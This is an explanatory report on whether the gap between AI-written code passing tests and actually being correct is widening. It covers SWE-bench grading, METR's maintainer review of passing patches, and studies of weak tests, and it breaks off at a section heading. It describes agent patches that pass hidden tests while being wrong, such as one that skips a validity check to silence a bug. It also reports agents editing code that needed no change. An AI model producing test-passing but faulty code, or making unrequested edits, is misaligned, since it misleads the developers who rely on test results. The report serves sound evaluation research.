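# Measuring whether the hidden-defect gap in AI-written code is widening

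## What the hidden-defect gap is and how it can be expressed in numbers

The hidden-defect gap is the difference between how good AI-written code appears to be and how good it is. Software teams judge a proposed change by running tests on it and, in many projects, by having a person review it. A hidden defect is a fault that neither the tests nor the reviewer caught. Software projects had hidden defects long before AI systems wrote code. It is not yet clear whether the rate of hidden defects is rising, or only their total number, as AI systems write a growing share of the code that people have to check.

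### Coding agents, pull requests and review

A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits a code change with little or no human help. OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code are among the best known. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 repositories (a repository is a project's stored code and its history) that put adoption of such agents at 22% to 29% in February 2026. GitHub, the platform that hosts these repositories, describes how its own agent works in *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. A developer assigns a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent then explores the code in a temporary environment, makes its edits, runs the tests and opens a pull request.

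A pull request (PR) is a proposed code change submitted for review. The stages in GitHub's *About pull requests* are the same for a person and an agent: the author works on a separate copy of the code, opens the PR, answers comments on particular lines, and revises. A maintainer decides which changes the project accepts, and accepting a PR into the code base is called merging it. Automated checks run alongside the discussion. The most important are tests, small programs that run part of the software on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include.

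How much of an agent's code people read before merging it varies widely. GitHub tells users to review Copilot's work thoroughly, and in projects that require approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count. Practice is often looser. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests opened in fairly popular repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Only 24.2% received a formal review, and 39.7% drew any review or comment from an account other than the author's. These figures probably understate how much code was read, because three of the five agents covered (Codex, Cursor and Claude Code) submit work under the name of the developer who started them, and that developer may have read the code beforehand without leaving a trace. In the 25,264 pull requests behind *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*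 (2026), the most common arrangement was for a single developer to both review and modify the agent's work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues say in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) that some teams skip human review altogether.

Agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a summary of GitHub's annual survey by the Japanese technology site @IT, gives the September number as 110 million. It also reports that 83% of agent-started pull requests in February merged within two weeks, against about 86% of the others. By September the agents' rate had risen to 90%, while the rate for the others had not changed. This rise in apparent success could reflect better code, more lenient review, or a shift towards easier tasks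 or towards projects where nobody else reads the changes.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real software fixes. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request) and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

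Each task separates the original pull request into two parts. One is the golden patch, the human-written fix that the project merged. The other is the set of tests that came with it. Grading then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. It does not see the golden patch or the tests that will decide its grade, which are therefore known as hidden tests.
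2. The agent edits the code. Its edits form a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove.
3. The grader applies the patch to the old repository and runs two groups of tests.
4. The "fail-to-pass" tests failed before the golden patch and pass after it. They must now pass, as a sign that the agent has solved the issue.
5. The "pass-to-pass" tests passed both before and after the golden patch. They must still pass, as a sign that the agent has broken nothing else.

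A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, and the benchmark score is the percentage of tasks resolved. Gloaguen and colleagues write *R* for the repository before the fix, *X* for the agent's patch, *R* ∘ *X* for the repository with the patch applied, and *T* for the set of hidden tests. The patch succeeds exactly when all tests in *T* pass on *R* ∘ *X*. This definition doesn't refer to the issue, so a patch that passes the tests succeeds whether or not it does what the user asked for.

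For example, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a task in which a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test added one assertion, that `kernS` returns the correct result for this expression. A patch that stopped the crash but made the function return a wrong answer for some other expression would pass the new assertion. An older test might catch the fault, but only if it covered the other expression.

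Jimenez and colleagues counted a median of 51 tests per task that check existing behaviour. Far fewer check the new behaviour. Only 40% of tasks have two or more fail-to-pass tests, and the rest rely on a single test to show that the issue is solved. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that the grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere in the repository without affecting its grade. They conclude that reported scores might be too high for this reason.

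A false pass is a wrong patch that the automated grader accepts, and a false fail is a correct patch that it rejects. OpenAI gives an example of a false fail from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue described an option that the software ignored. The hidden test required the software to raise a deprecation warning in the exact words that the maintainers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see. An agent that made the option work would fail the test, even though that is a reasonable reading of the issue.

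False fails were the main reason for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released with SWE-bench's creators in August 2024. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks, with three developers on each, and dropped a task if any of the three saw a serious problem. The developers rated whether the issue was clear enough to act on and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They did not rate whether the tests would accept invalid ones, though they could report other major problems in a free-text field. The screening could therefore remove many false fails while leaving most false passes in place. The subset was the standard test of coding agents for a time. OpenAI has since stopped using it, as the title of its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* indicates, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on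 its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, is a harder successor to SWE-bench. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories: 731 public, 858 held back to detect overfitting, and 276 from the private code of start-ups. It leaves out small edits, and its average golden patch changes 107 lines across 4 files, compared with 33 lines and fewer than 2 files in the original SWE-bench. To limit contamination (the presence of benchmark tasks or their solutions in a model's training data), it uses private code and public code under licences that discourage commercial reuse. Each task includes a list of requirements and, where needed, the function names that the tests expect, so that a valid solution does not fail over a name. Grading works as in SWE-bench, with human-reviewed tests of both kinds, so a wrong patch can still pass.

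### Apparent success minus actual success

The hidden-defect gap can now have an exact definition. Take a set of code changes. Let *A* be the share that appear sound, meaning that they pass the tests or the review in question, and let *S* be the share that are sound. The gap is

*G* = *A* − *S*.

If 65% of an agent's patches pass and 50% are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points.

*A* includes false passes and leaves out false fails, so *G* equals the share of false passes minus the share of false fails, and it can understate hidden defects. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are sound, and the grader accepts 50 of the sound ones and 15 of the 40 faulty ones. Then *A* is 65%, *S* is 60%, and the gap is only 5 points, although 15 faulty patches passed. If someone then fixes the grader so that it also accepts the other 10 sound patches, the gap rises to 15 points, although the agent's code hasn't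 changed. A study of hidden defects therefore needs to report false passes separately wherever it can.

A larger difficulty is that nobody can observe *S*. To know that a change is sound, we would have to know how the software behaves on every input and in every situation its users will meet, and what they wanted it to do there. Tests sample a few of those inputs, reviewers reason about some more, and users come across others. But faults that no user triggers leave no record, and others may go unreported, or be fixed years later without anyone tracing them to the change that introduced them.

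Researchers therefore replace *S* with an estimate from a second, stricter check, such as additional tests, a maintainer's judgment or the later history of the code. The measured gap is too small if this check also misses defects, and too large if it rejects sound changes. Expert reviewers can reject sound changes too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers who did not know where the patches came from accepted only 68% of the golden patches, all of which their projects had once merged. If the second check is stricter this year than last year, it finds more faults in code of the same quality, and the measured gap grows. A claim about a trend needs the same check in both years, or some way to correct for the difference.

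Even when a change passes its tests and works correctly, a maintainer may reject it because it is verbose, ignores the project's conventions or duplicates an existing function. These problems matter because somebody has to maintain the code, but they are not hidden defects in the sense used here. METR had its maintainers choose from three reasons for each rejection: failure of core functionality, breakage of other code, and poor code quality. Only the first two describe defects.

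Some cases are hard to classify as either hidden defects or quality problems. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents 200 bug reports that earlier changes had already resolved, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The agents edited the working code in 35% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and its surrounding software. An unneeded edit is a potential hidden defect if it makes the program's behaviour worse and the tests still pass, but it is only clutter if the behaviour stays correct. The count of unneeded edits does not separate the two, and a study that counts quality problems as well as defects will report a wider gap than one that counts only wrong behaviour.

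### Defects, volume and review effort

In a working project the quantity of practical interest is usually the escaped defect: a defect still present after a change has been accepted into the code base. The escape rate is the number of escaped defects divided by the number of accepted changes. It depends on how often changes arrive with a defect and on the detection rate, the share of the defects present that a reviewer or a test finds. If each defective change has one defect, and if developers repair whatever the reviewers find and then merge the change, then

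escape rate = share of changes with a defect × (1 − detection rate).

An invented example shows how far the possible measures can diverge. In Year 1 a company's agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 20% are defective. Reviewers spend 500 hours and catch 70% of the defects. In Year 2 the agents submit 3,000 changes, of which 10% are defective. Reviewers have 750 hours to check them and catch 50% of the defects.

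| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Defective changes | 200 | 300 |
| Defects caught | 140 | 150 |
| Defects escaped | 60 | 150 |
| Review hours | 500 | 750 |
| Escapes per change | 6% | 5% |
| Escapes per review hour | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Share of defects missed | 30% | 50% |

The escape rate fell from 6% to 5%, so a change picked at random from the code base is a little more trustworthy in Year 2. The users of the software nevertheless have 150 new defects to contend with where they had 60 before, and the reviewers now miss half of what they are there to find. "The gap is widening" is false for escapes per change and true for the other measures. The statement has to name its denominator before anyone can check it. (If the company rejected defective changes outright instead of repairing them, fewer changes would be accepted and the escape rates would be 7.0% and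 5.3%. The direction is the same.)

Kumari reports in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* that nearly four times as many pull requests were merged on GitHub in September 2026 as a year earlier. If the escape rate and the amount of work in each merged change had stayed the same, the number of escaped defects would also have risen nearly fourfold. The escape rate would have had to fall by almost three quarters to keep that number constant.

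Review effort, the human time spent checking a change before it is accepted, can enter the calculation in two ways. The simpler is to divide escaped defects by review hours, as in the table. This measure is seriously flawed because it equals the escape rate divided by the review time per change, so it falls when reviewers spend more hours, even if they find nothing more. Had the Year 2 reviewers taken 1,500 hours and caught the same 150 defects, escapes per review hour would have been 0.10. The company would appear to have improved on Year 1, although the extra 750 hours had caught no more defects. The measure also rises when reviewers spend less time. It rose from 0.12 to 0.20 because review time per change dropped from 30 minutes to 15, even though the escape rate itself went down.

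A better measure is the escape rate at a fixed review time per change, which is the share of changes that still carry a defect after a reviewer has checked each one for, say, 30 minutes. Extra hours can lower this rate only if they find defects. The table gives rates for different review times, 6% at 30 minutes for Year 1 and 5% at 15 minutes for Year 2. Provided that a longer review never makes reviewers catch fewer defects, the Year 2 rate at 30 minutes would have been 5% or less. At equal effort, the gap in the example therefore narrowed, although the amount of code grew and the reviewers' hours did not grow with it.

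Real projects seldom record what this measure requires. GitHub's pull-request statistics for organisations using its agent include the number of pull requests created and merged and the median time to merge, but a pull request can spend most of that time waiting for somebody to start reviewing it. Some teams are also abandoning pull requests. Zed, which makes a code editor, disabled them on the repository of its tool Delta, where developers write, review and integrate changes inside their conversations with agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) counts 570 changes by 33 people there by mid-September, none of which would appear in a sample of new pull requests. The detection rate is harder to obtain than the review hours, because it requires knowing how many defects the code contained. Researchers can estimate it by planting known faults, called seeded defects, and counting how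 many of them reviewers catch in a set time.

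## METR's test of whether maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench

Measuring the gap requires a stricter second check, and maintainers' judgment is a natural choice. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the largest test of this kind in March 2026. Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush asked maintainers of three projects whether they would merge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified, and estimated how the difference between test results and merge decisions changed from one model to the next.

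METR (2025) had tried the idea on a small scale in August 2025. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source repositories. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed all the tests from the original pull request in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged none ready to merge, though four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one did not do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing pull request mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

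Four passing patches, one of which had a functional failure, are too few to estimate a failure rate. The reviewers were also METR staff rather than maintainers, knew that an agent had written the code, and had no human patches for comparison. The 2026 study addressed each of these limitations.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews as high quality. Their projects account for 3 of the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 tasks. The models' test scores on these 95 tasks were close to their scores on the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably typical in difficulty.

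The AI patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the original version), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. METR favoured Anthropic's models because they had led the benchmark for most of its history. It removed stray debugging files and uploaded each patch to a private copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. The maintainers then reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would.

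The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests: 30 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Claude 4 Opus, 61 from GPT-5 and 63 from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The other 31 had failed the tests and were included as a side check. METR also mixed in 47 golden patches, a random half of the human fixes for the same tasks.

The maintainers reviewed the patches without being told which came from a model. METR acknowledges that they may sometimes have guessed, either from features typical of AI-written code or because they recognised a golden patch as code already in their project. Each maintainer also saw the same issue several times with different patches, which might have made them stricter or more lenient over time. METR checked for this and found no such effect. The chance of acceptance changed by 1.6 percentage points from one round of reviews to the next,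 with a standard error of 3.7.

For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. Unlike in normal review, the projects' automated checks could not run on such old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

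Maintainers in this study refused a patch when they wanted changes to it. In a real project the author would usually make the changes and resubmit, but the agents had only one attempt. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable code, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems.

### How METR turned decisions into scores

METR calculated the scores in five steps:

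1. Count every patch that failed the tests as rejected.
2. For every patch that passed, use the maintainer's decision.
3. Divide the number of accepted patches by the number of all patches from that model. The result is the raw merge rate.
4. Divide the raw merge rate by 68%, the share of golden patches that the maintainers accepted. A model with a raw merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.
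5. Subtract the adjusted score from the model's test score. The test score needs no adjustment, because all golden patches pass the tests.

The first step saved the maintainers from reading patches that were probably wrong. It relies on the assumption that the tests produce no false fails, meaning the whole gap consists of false passes. METR defends this assumption by pointing out that OpenAI had screened the benchmark for tests that reject valid solutions, and that when the maintainers did read 31 failing patches, they found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered.

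One in 27 is 3.7%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 19%, and METR did not pick the 31 patches at random. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible. METR's results were similar after it corrected the scores for the false fails it had observed.

Dividing by 68% corrects for disagreement among maintainers. All the golden patches had once been merged, so a refusal today may reflect a different reviewer's taste or a change in the project's standards. Most of the refused patches were probably close to acceptable, since maintainers rated the average golden patch 90% of the way to being mergeable and about 85% of golden patches at 80% or higher.

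The correction assumes that maintainers reject acceptable AI patches as often as they reject golden ones. If they recognised some golden patches and approved them for that reason, the 68% baseline is too high and the adjusted gap is too wide. The baseline is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 81% from 47 patches, and METR's standard errors don't include this uncertainty.

### The difference between test scores and merge decisions

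Averaged over the five models, the test score was 24.2 percentage points above the adjusted merge score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points (standard error 2.2).

These two figures are enough to work out the average rates behind them. Let *A* be the average test score and *M* the average raw merge rate. Then

*A* − *M* = 34.9 and *A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *M* × (1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so *M* is about 23% and *A* about 58%. Out of every 100 attempts, about 58 passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 23 of those and sent back the other 35.

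The maintainers refused about 60% of the passing patches. The adjustment lowers this to a little over 40%, which METR rounds to "roughly half" in its summary. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) gives one half to two thirds, depending on the model, which matches the unadjusted rates.

The difference is too large for the weaknesses of the method to explain. It would still be about 16 points if the baseline were 55% instead of 68%, and about 30 points if the baseline were 81%. The difference appears in all three repositories. METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch succeeds if the maintainer judges it to be more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The unadjusted difference under that standard was 23.8 points (2.0).

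METR also expressed the result as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant that maintainers would merge the patch. These lengths are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Becker commented that even two- to tenfold differences disappear quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, agents would meet the maintainers' standard on 50-minute tasks 8 to 16 months after they met the tests' standard. But the test-based horizon would also grow during that time, so rapid progress alone doesn't make the two horizons converge.

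### Whether the difference grew

METR fitted one straight line to the five models' test scores by release date and another to their adjusted merge scores. The merge scores rose by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which suggests that the gap between them was widening. However, the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 20 points, so the data are also compatible with no widening.

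METR repeated the calculation in several ways. The table gives standard errors in brackets, and the last column is the yearly change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

| Version of the analysis | Test score minus merge score (points) | Yearly change in the difference (points) | 95% interval for the yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) | −1 to 20 |
| No adjustment for golden patches | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) | 6 to 25 |
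| No adjustment, lenient standard | 23.8 (2.0) | 12.3 (4.0) | 4 to 20 |
| Leading models only | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) | −20 to 28 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) | −32 to 8 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) | 7 to 36 |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) | 3 to 44 |

The first column of results is positive and many standard errors from zero in every row. The yearly change is much less stable. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a very wide interval, when METR keeps only models that led the benchmark at release. This drops only GPT-5, so more than half of the estimated widening depended on including that model.

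The difference appears to have narrowed by 12 points a year in scikit-learn but widened by more than 20 in Sphinx and pytest. These samples are small. The software developer Simon Willison counted 44 Sphinx tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 32 from scikit-learn and 19 from pytest, so a single decision about a pytest patch moves that project's raw merge rate by 5 points. Sphinx and pytest also had only one reviewer each, so it is impossible to separate the project's habits from the reviewer's.

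All the intervals in the table are probably too narrow, because METR calculated them by resampling patches while holding the five models fixed. They reflect how much the result might change with other patches from the same models, but not with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from mid-2024 and the other four models from 2025, so the slope of each line depends heavily on that one model. Reviewing more patches from the same five models would not fix this. METR calls the trend result "only weak evidence".

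The unadjusted gap widens by 15.5 points a year, which is more than three standard errors from zero. Much of this widening would have occurred even if the quality of passing patches had stayed the same. For example, if maintainers always refuse 60% of passing patches, they refuse 18 from an earlier model that passes 30 tasks in 100 and 36 from a later model that passes 60. The gap doubles even though passing patches from the two models are equally trustworthy.

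METR's figures fit this account well. The same algebra as before, applied to the two yearly changes of 15.5 and 9.6 points, implies that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and raw merge rates by about 12.5. If maintainers had accepted the same share (about 39%) of passing patches from every model, merge rates would have risen by 11 points a year and the gap between the two would have grown by 17, slightly more than the actual 15.5. These are averages over a noisy series, but they show no sign that passing patches were becoming less reliable.

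The gap widened when measured per task attempted, because test scores overstated the number of mergeable patches by more each year. Measured per passing patch, the overstatement appears to have stayed about the same or fallen a little. The per-task figure matters to forecasters who use benchmark scores to measure usefulness, while the per-patch figure matters to teams that merge whatever passes their tests, since only passing patches reach their code base.

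### Why the maintainers refused patches

METR gave its maintainers three reasons to choose from when refusing a patch. Functional failure and damage to other code point to a defect, but poor code quality does not. A few refusals had no recorded reason. METR shows the share for each reason in a chart and describes the changes between models in words. The table lists these descriptions with the number of passing patches and the two time horizons.

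| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by tests | Horizon by merge decisions | METR's account of the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | Many more passes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more functional failures among them |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Fewer test failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more patches refused only for poor code quality |
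| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Mainly better code quality than Claude 4 Opus |

METR, quoted in The Decoder, said functional failures made up "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals. Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, commenting on the results for LeadDev, noted that maintainers rarely refused a patch because it damaged other code. He took this as a sign that patches that pass the grader generally work for the project, and he considered many of the refusals over quality a matter of personal opinion.

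If only functional failures and damage to other code count, the gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate must be smaller than the unadjusted 35 points. Its size depends on what share of the refusals were for those reasons. If a third were, about 12 attempts in 100 would have passed the tests with a defect that the maintainer noticed. If two thirds were, the figure would be about 23. Dividing by 68% would no longer be the right correction, because maintainers may have refused golden patches over style too. The right baseline would be the share of golden patches that they refused for a functional reason.

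The trend changes even more than the level. The clearest increase in functional failures came between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the number of passing patches also rose from 30 to 51. For later models, METR mostly describes changes in code quality. Claude 4 Opus produced more patches whose only fault was their style, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on style. GPT-5, on which much of the estimated widening depends, stood out for poor code quality, which is not a hidden defect. METR's data therefore support a widening gap in mergeability more than a widening gap in defects, and the evidence for a widening defect gap comes largely from the oldest model in the sample.

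The maintainers may also have erred in the other direction, by accepting patches that contained defects. They could not run the projects' checks, and they knew that every patch had passed a grader, which may have made them less suspicious about behaviour. Stronger tests do find wrong patches that the benchmark's tests accept. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) examined 60 agent patches for the web framework Django that had passed the benchmark's tests but failed stronger ones, and a review of each patch confirmed that 52 were wrong. A count of the functional failures that maintainers noticed would therefore miss some defects.

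The tests missed the failures that maintainers noticed, but a project with careful review would have caught them. METR's figures describe what a team would let through if it relied on tests alone, not the escape rate after review. METR asked the maintainers how long each review took, which is a step towards comparing results at equal review effort, but its published analysis does not use the times.

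### Whether merge rates rose at all

METR's straight-line fit shows merge rates rising, but more slowly than test scores. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post written in response on Entropic Thoughts, proposes instead that the merge rate rose once, near the end of 2024, and has been flat since.

The post compares the two descriptions by leave-one-out cross-validation. It fits a sloped line or a step to four of the five models, predicts the fifth model's merge rate and squares the error. It repeats this for each model and averages the squared errors. The post calls this average a Brier score, and lower is better. The sloped line scored 0.0129 and the step 0.0117. A constant merge rate from mid-2024 to late 2025 scored best, at 0.0100. Entropic Thoughts concludes that language models had not become better at programming for over a year.

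If merge rates really were flat during 2025, the gap between test pass rates and merge rates widened faster in that period than METR's main result suggests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 12 more of the 95 tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seven months earlier. With no rise in merges, the gap would have grown by 12 tasks.

Five data points are too few to choose between these descriptions. The square roots of the three scores give typical prediction errors of 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the step's error was less than one point lower than the slope's. Each model's merge rate is also uncertain by about 12 adjusted points either way, because it is based on about 95 patches. The method is also poorly suited to this data set. When it removes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it must extend a line through four models from 2025 back to the middle of 2024, which can produce a large error even if the true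 trend is a line. The problem is worse in principle for the step, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model before it, and removing that model leaves no data for estimating the earlier level. The post does not explain how this was handled.

The choice of models matters as much as their number. The five come from two companies and differ in size and price, so a line through them mixes progress over time with differences between products. Within Anthropic's Sonnet series alone, the horizon based on merge decisions rose from 2 to 6 to 8 minutes, though three Sonnet models are no better a basis for a trend than five mixed ones. The results for 2025 look flat because of Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5, at 4 and 2 minutes.

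Merge decisions can also hide improvement. A patch with one fault and a patch with five both count as refused, so a model can improve considerably before its merge rate rises. Claude 4 Opus, for example, turned many test failures into working patches with poor style, but its merge rate barely changed.

### The series ends with Claude 4.5 Sonnet

The newest model in METR's test dates from September 2025. METR's *Notes* page, which lists its shorter research updates, shows no further maintainer review up to mid-November 2026. Test scores have risen a great deal since September 2025. In results from Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 passes about 97% of SWE-bench Verified. It passes 98% of the tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes, 97% of those that take up to an hour and 90% of those that take one to four hours.

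With test scores so close to the maximum, any further change in the difference has to come almost entirely from merge decisions. The adjusted difference would be about 41 points if maintainers accepted 39% of such a model's passing patches, the average in METR's sample, and zero if they accepted 68%, the same share as for golden patches. No published review shows where in this range the models of 2026 fall.

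New reviews would extend METR's series only if the conditions matched. METR used runs from before February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits the repository. Patches from a 2026 model on the new scaffold would reflect changes in both the model and the scaffold, so METR would have to rerun at least some of the older models. METR also warns that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code. Mixing patches from the first study into a new round, without telling the reviewers, would show whether their standards had shifted.

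## Patches that pass SWE-bench because its tests are too weak

METR needed a maintainer's time for every patch it judged. A second check that takes less human time is to run more tests on patches that have already passed and count how many of those patches fail. Researchers have done this since 2024. Their estimates of the false-pass share (the share of passing patches that are wrong) range from about 1% to more than 25%, mainly because some used much stronger tests than others.

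### How a wrong patch passes

In the `kernS` example, a patch could handle the reported case, get a neighbouring one wrong and still pass. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a real patch of this kind, also for SymPy. A user had switched off SymPy's automatic evaluation of expressions and found that the program then refused to create the point (1, 2), complaining of imaginary coordinates. The fault was in this check:

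```
if any(a.is_number and im(a) for a in coords):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

For each coordinate `a`, `im(a)` is its imaginary part. With evaluation on, `im(1)` becomes 0, which Python treats as false, so the program raises no error. With evaluation off, `im(1)` remains an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true, so the program raises the error even though 1 has no imaginary part.

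The golden patch replaces `im(a)` with `im(a).is_zero is False`, so SymPy raises the error only when it can determine that the imaginary part is not zero. The agent CodeStory kept the faulty condition but put it under a new line, `if evaluate:`, which skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the reported error, but also the correct error for a point such as (*i*, 1), where *i* is the square root of −1.

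| Point | Evaluation | Before the fix | Agent's patch | Golden patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | on | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| (1, 2) | off | error (the reported bug) | accepted | accepted |
| (*i*, 1) | on | error | error | error |
| (*i*, 1) | off | error | accepted (wrong) | error |

The benchmark's tests did not cover the case in the last row, so the patch passed. The patch made the program worse in that case, because the old code had rejected the point.

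In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why tests miss incorrect patches. They introduced small errors into the golden patches of SWE-bench Verified, and for 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one of the altered patches still passed the tests. They then examined a sample of 77 of these tasks. In 43, the tests tried too few inputs. In 15 they skipped a code path that the fix had also changed, in 13 they checked too little of the result, and in 6 they left out some condition of the environment.

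These faults were artificial, but agents make similar ones. One Django fix changed the output of `escape()`, which `urlize()` takes as input. The golden patch updated both functions. The agent Trae updated only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests didn't call `urlize()`.

### Running all of a project's tests

In the earliest of these studies, *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read passing patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, on the original SWE-bench. They found weak tests and issues that gave away the solution. They then built a new set of tasks from issues written after the models' training data ended. The new tasks had no leaked solutions, but their tests were still too weak.

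Reading patches is slow and has to be repeated for every new patch. Wang and colleagues started with a simpler check that uses the project's existing tests. For 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, they ran every test file in the repository, including those that SWE-bench does not run, once with the agent's patch and once with the golden patch. They counted a patch as wrong if it failed a test that the golden patch passed. They ignored formatting tests and repeated the relevant tests 20 times to exclude those with unstable results.

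In total, 68 patches (7.8%) failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. This is the most reliable of these estimates because the projects' own developers wrote the tests, so it didn't rely on a language model to infer what the software should do. It is also a minimum, because patches can contain faults that no developer has written a test for, such as the one in CodeStory's SymPy patch.

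### Comparing a patch with the golden patch

To look for such faults, Wang and colleagues built a tool called PatchDiff, which searches for inputs on which the agent's patch and the golden patch behave differently. It works in three steps:

1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions call which. From these records it picks functions that developers already test directly and that lead to the changed code.
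2. It gives a language model (GPT-4o mini) both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other.
3. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with unstable results.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Such a difference shows only that the patches are not equivalent, though later work, such as that of Li and colleagues, sometimes treats this figure as the share of wrong patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the repository made clear what the software should do.

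In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved a figure object to a file. With the agent's fix, a reloaded figure has no canvas (the surface it is drawn on), whereas with the golden fix the canvas is still accessible. The only request in the issue was to stop the crash, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are certainly wrong. Running all the developers' tests exposed another 23 that PatchDiff missed. Together, these two groups make up about 11% of all passing patches and inflate the agents' scores by a little over 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. Better testing alone cannot narrow the range between 11% and 31%, because somebody has to decide what the software was supposed to do.

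### Adding permanent tests to the benchmark

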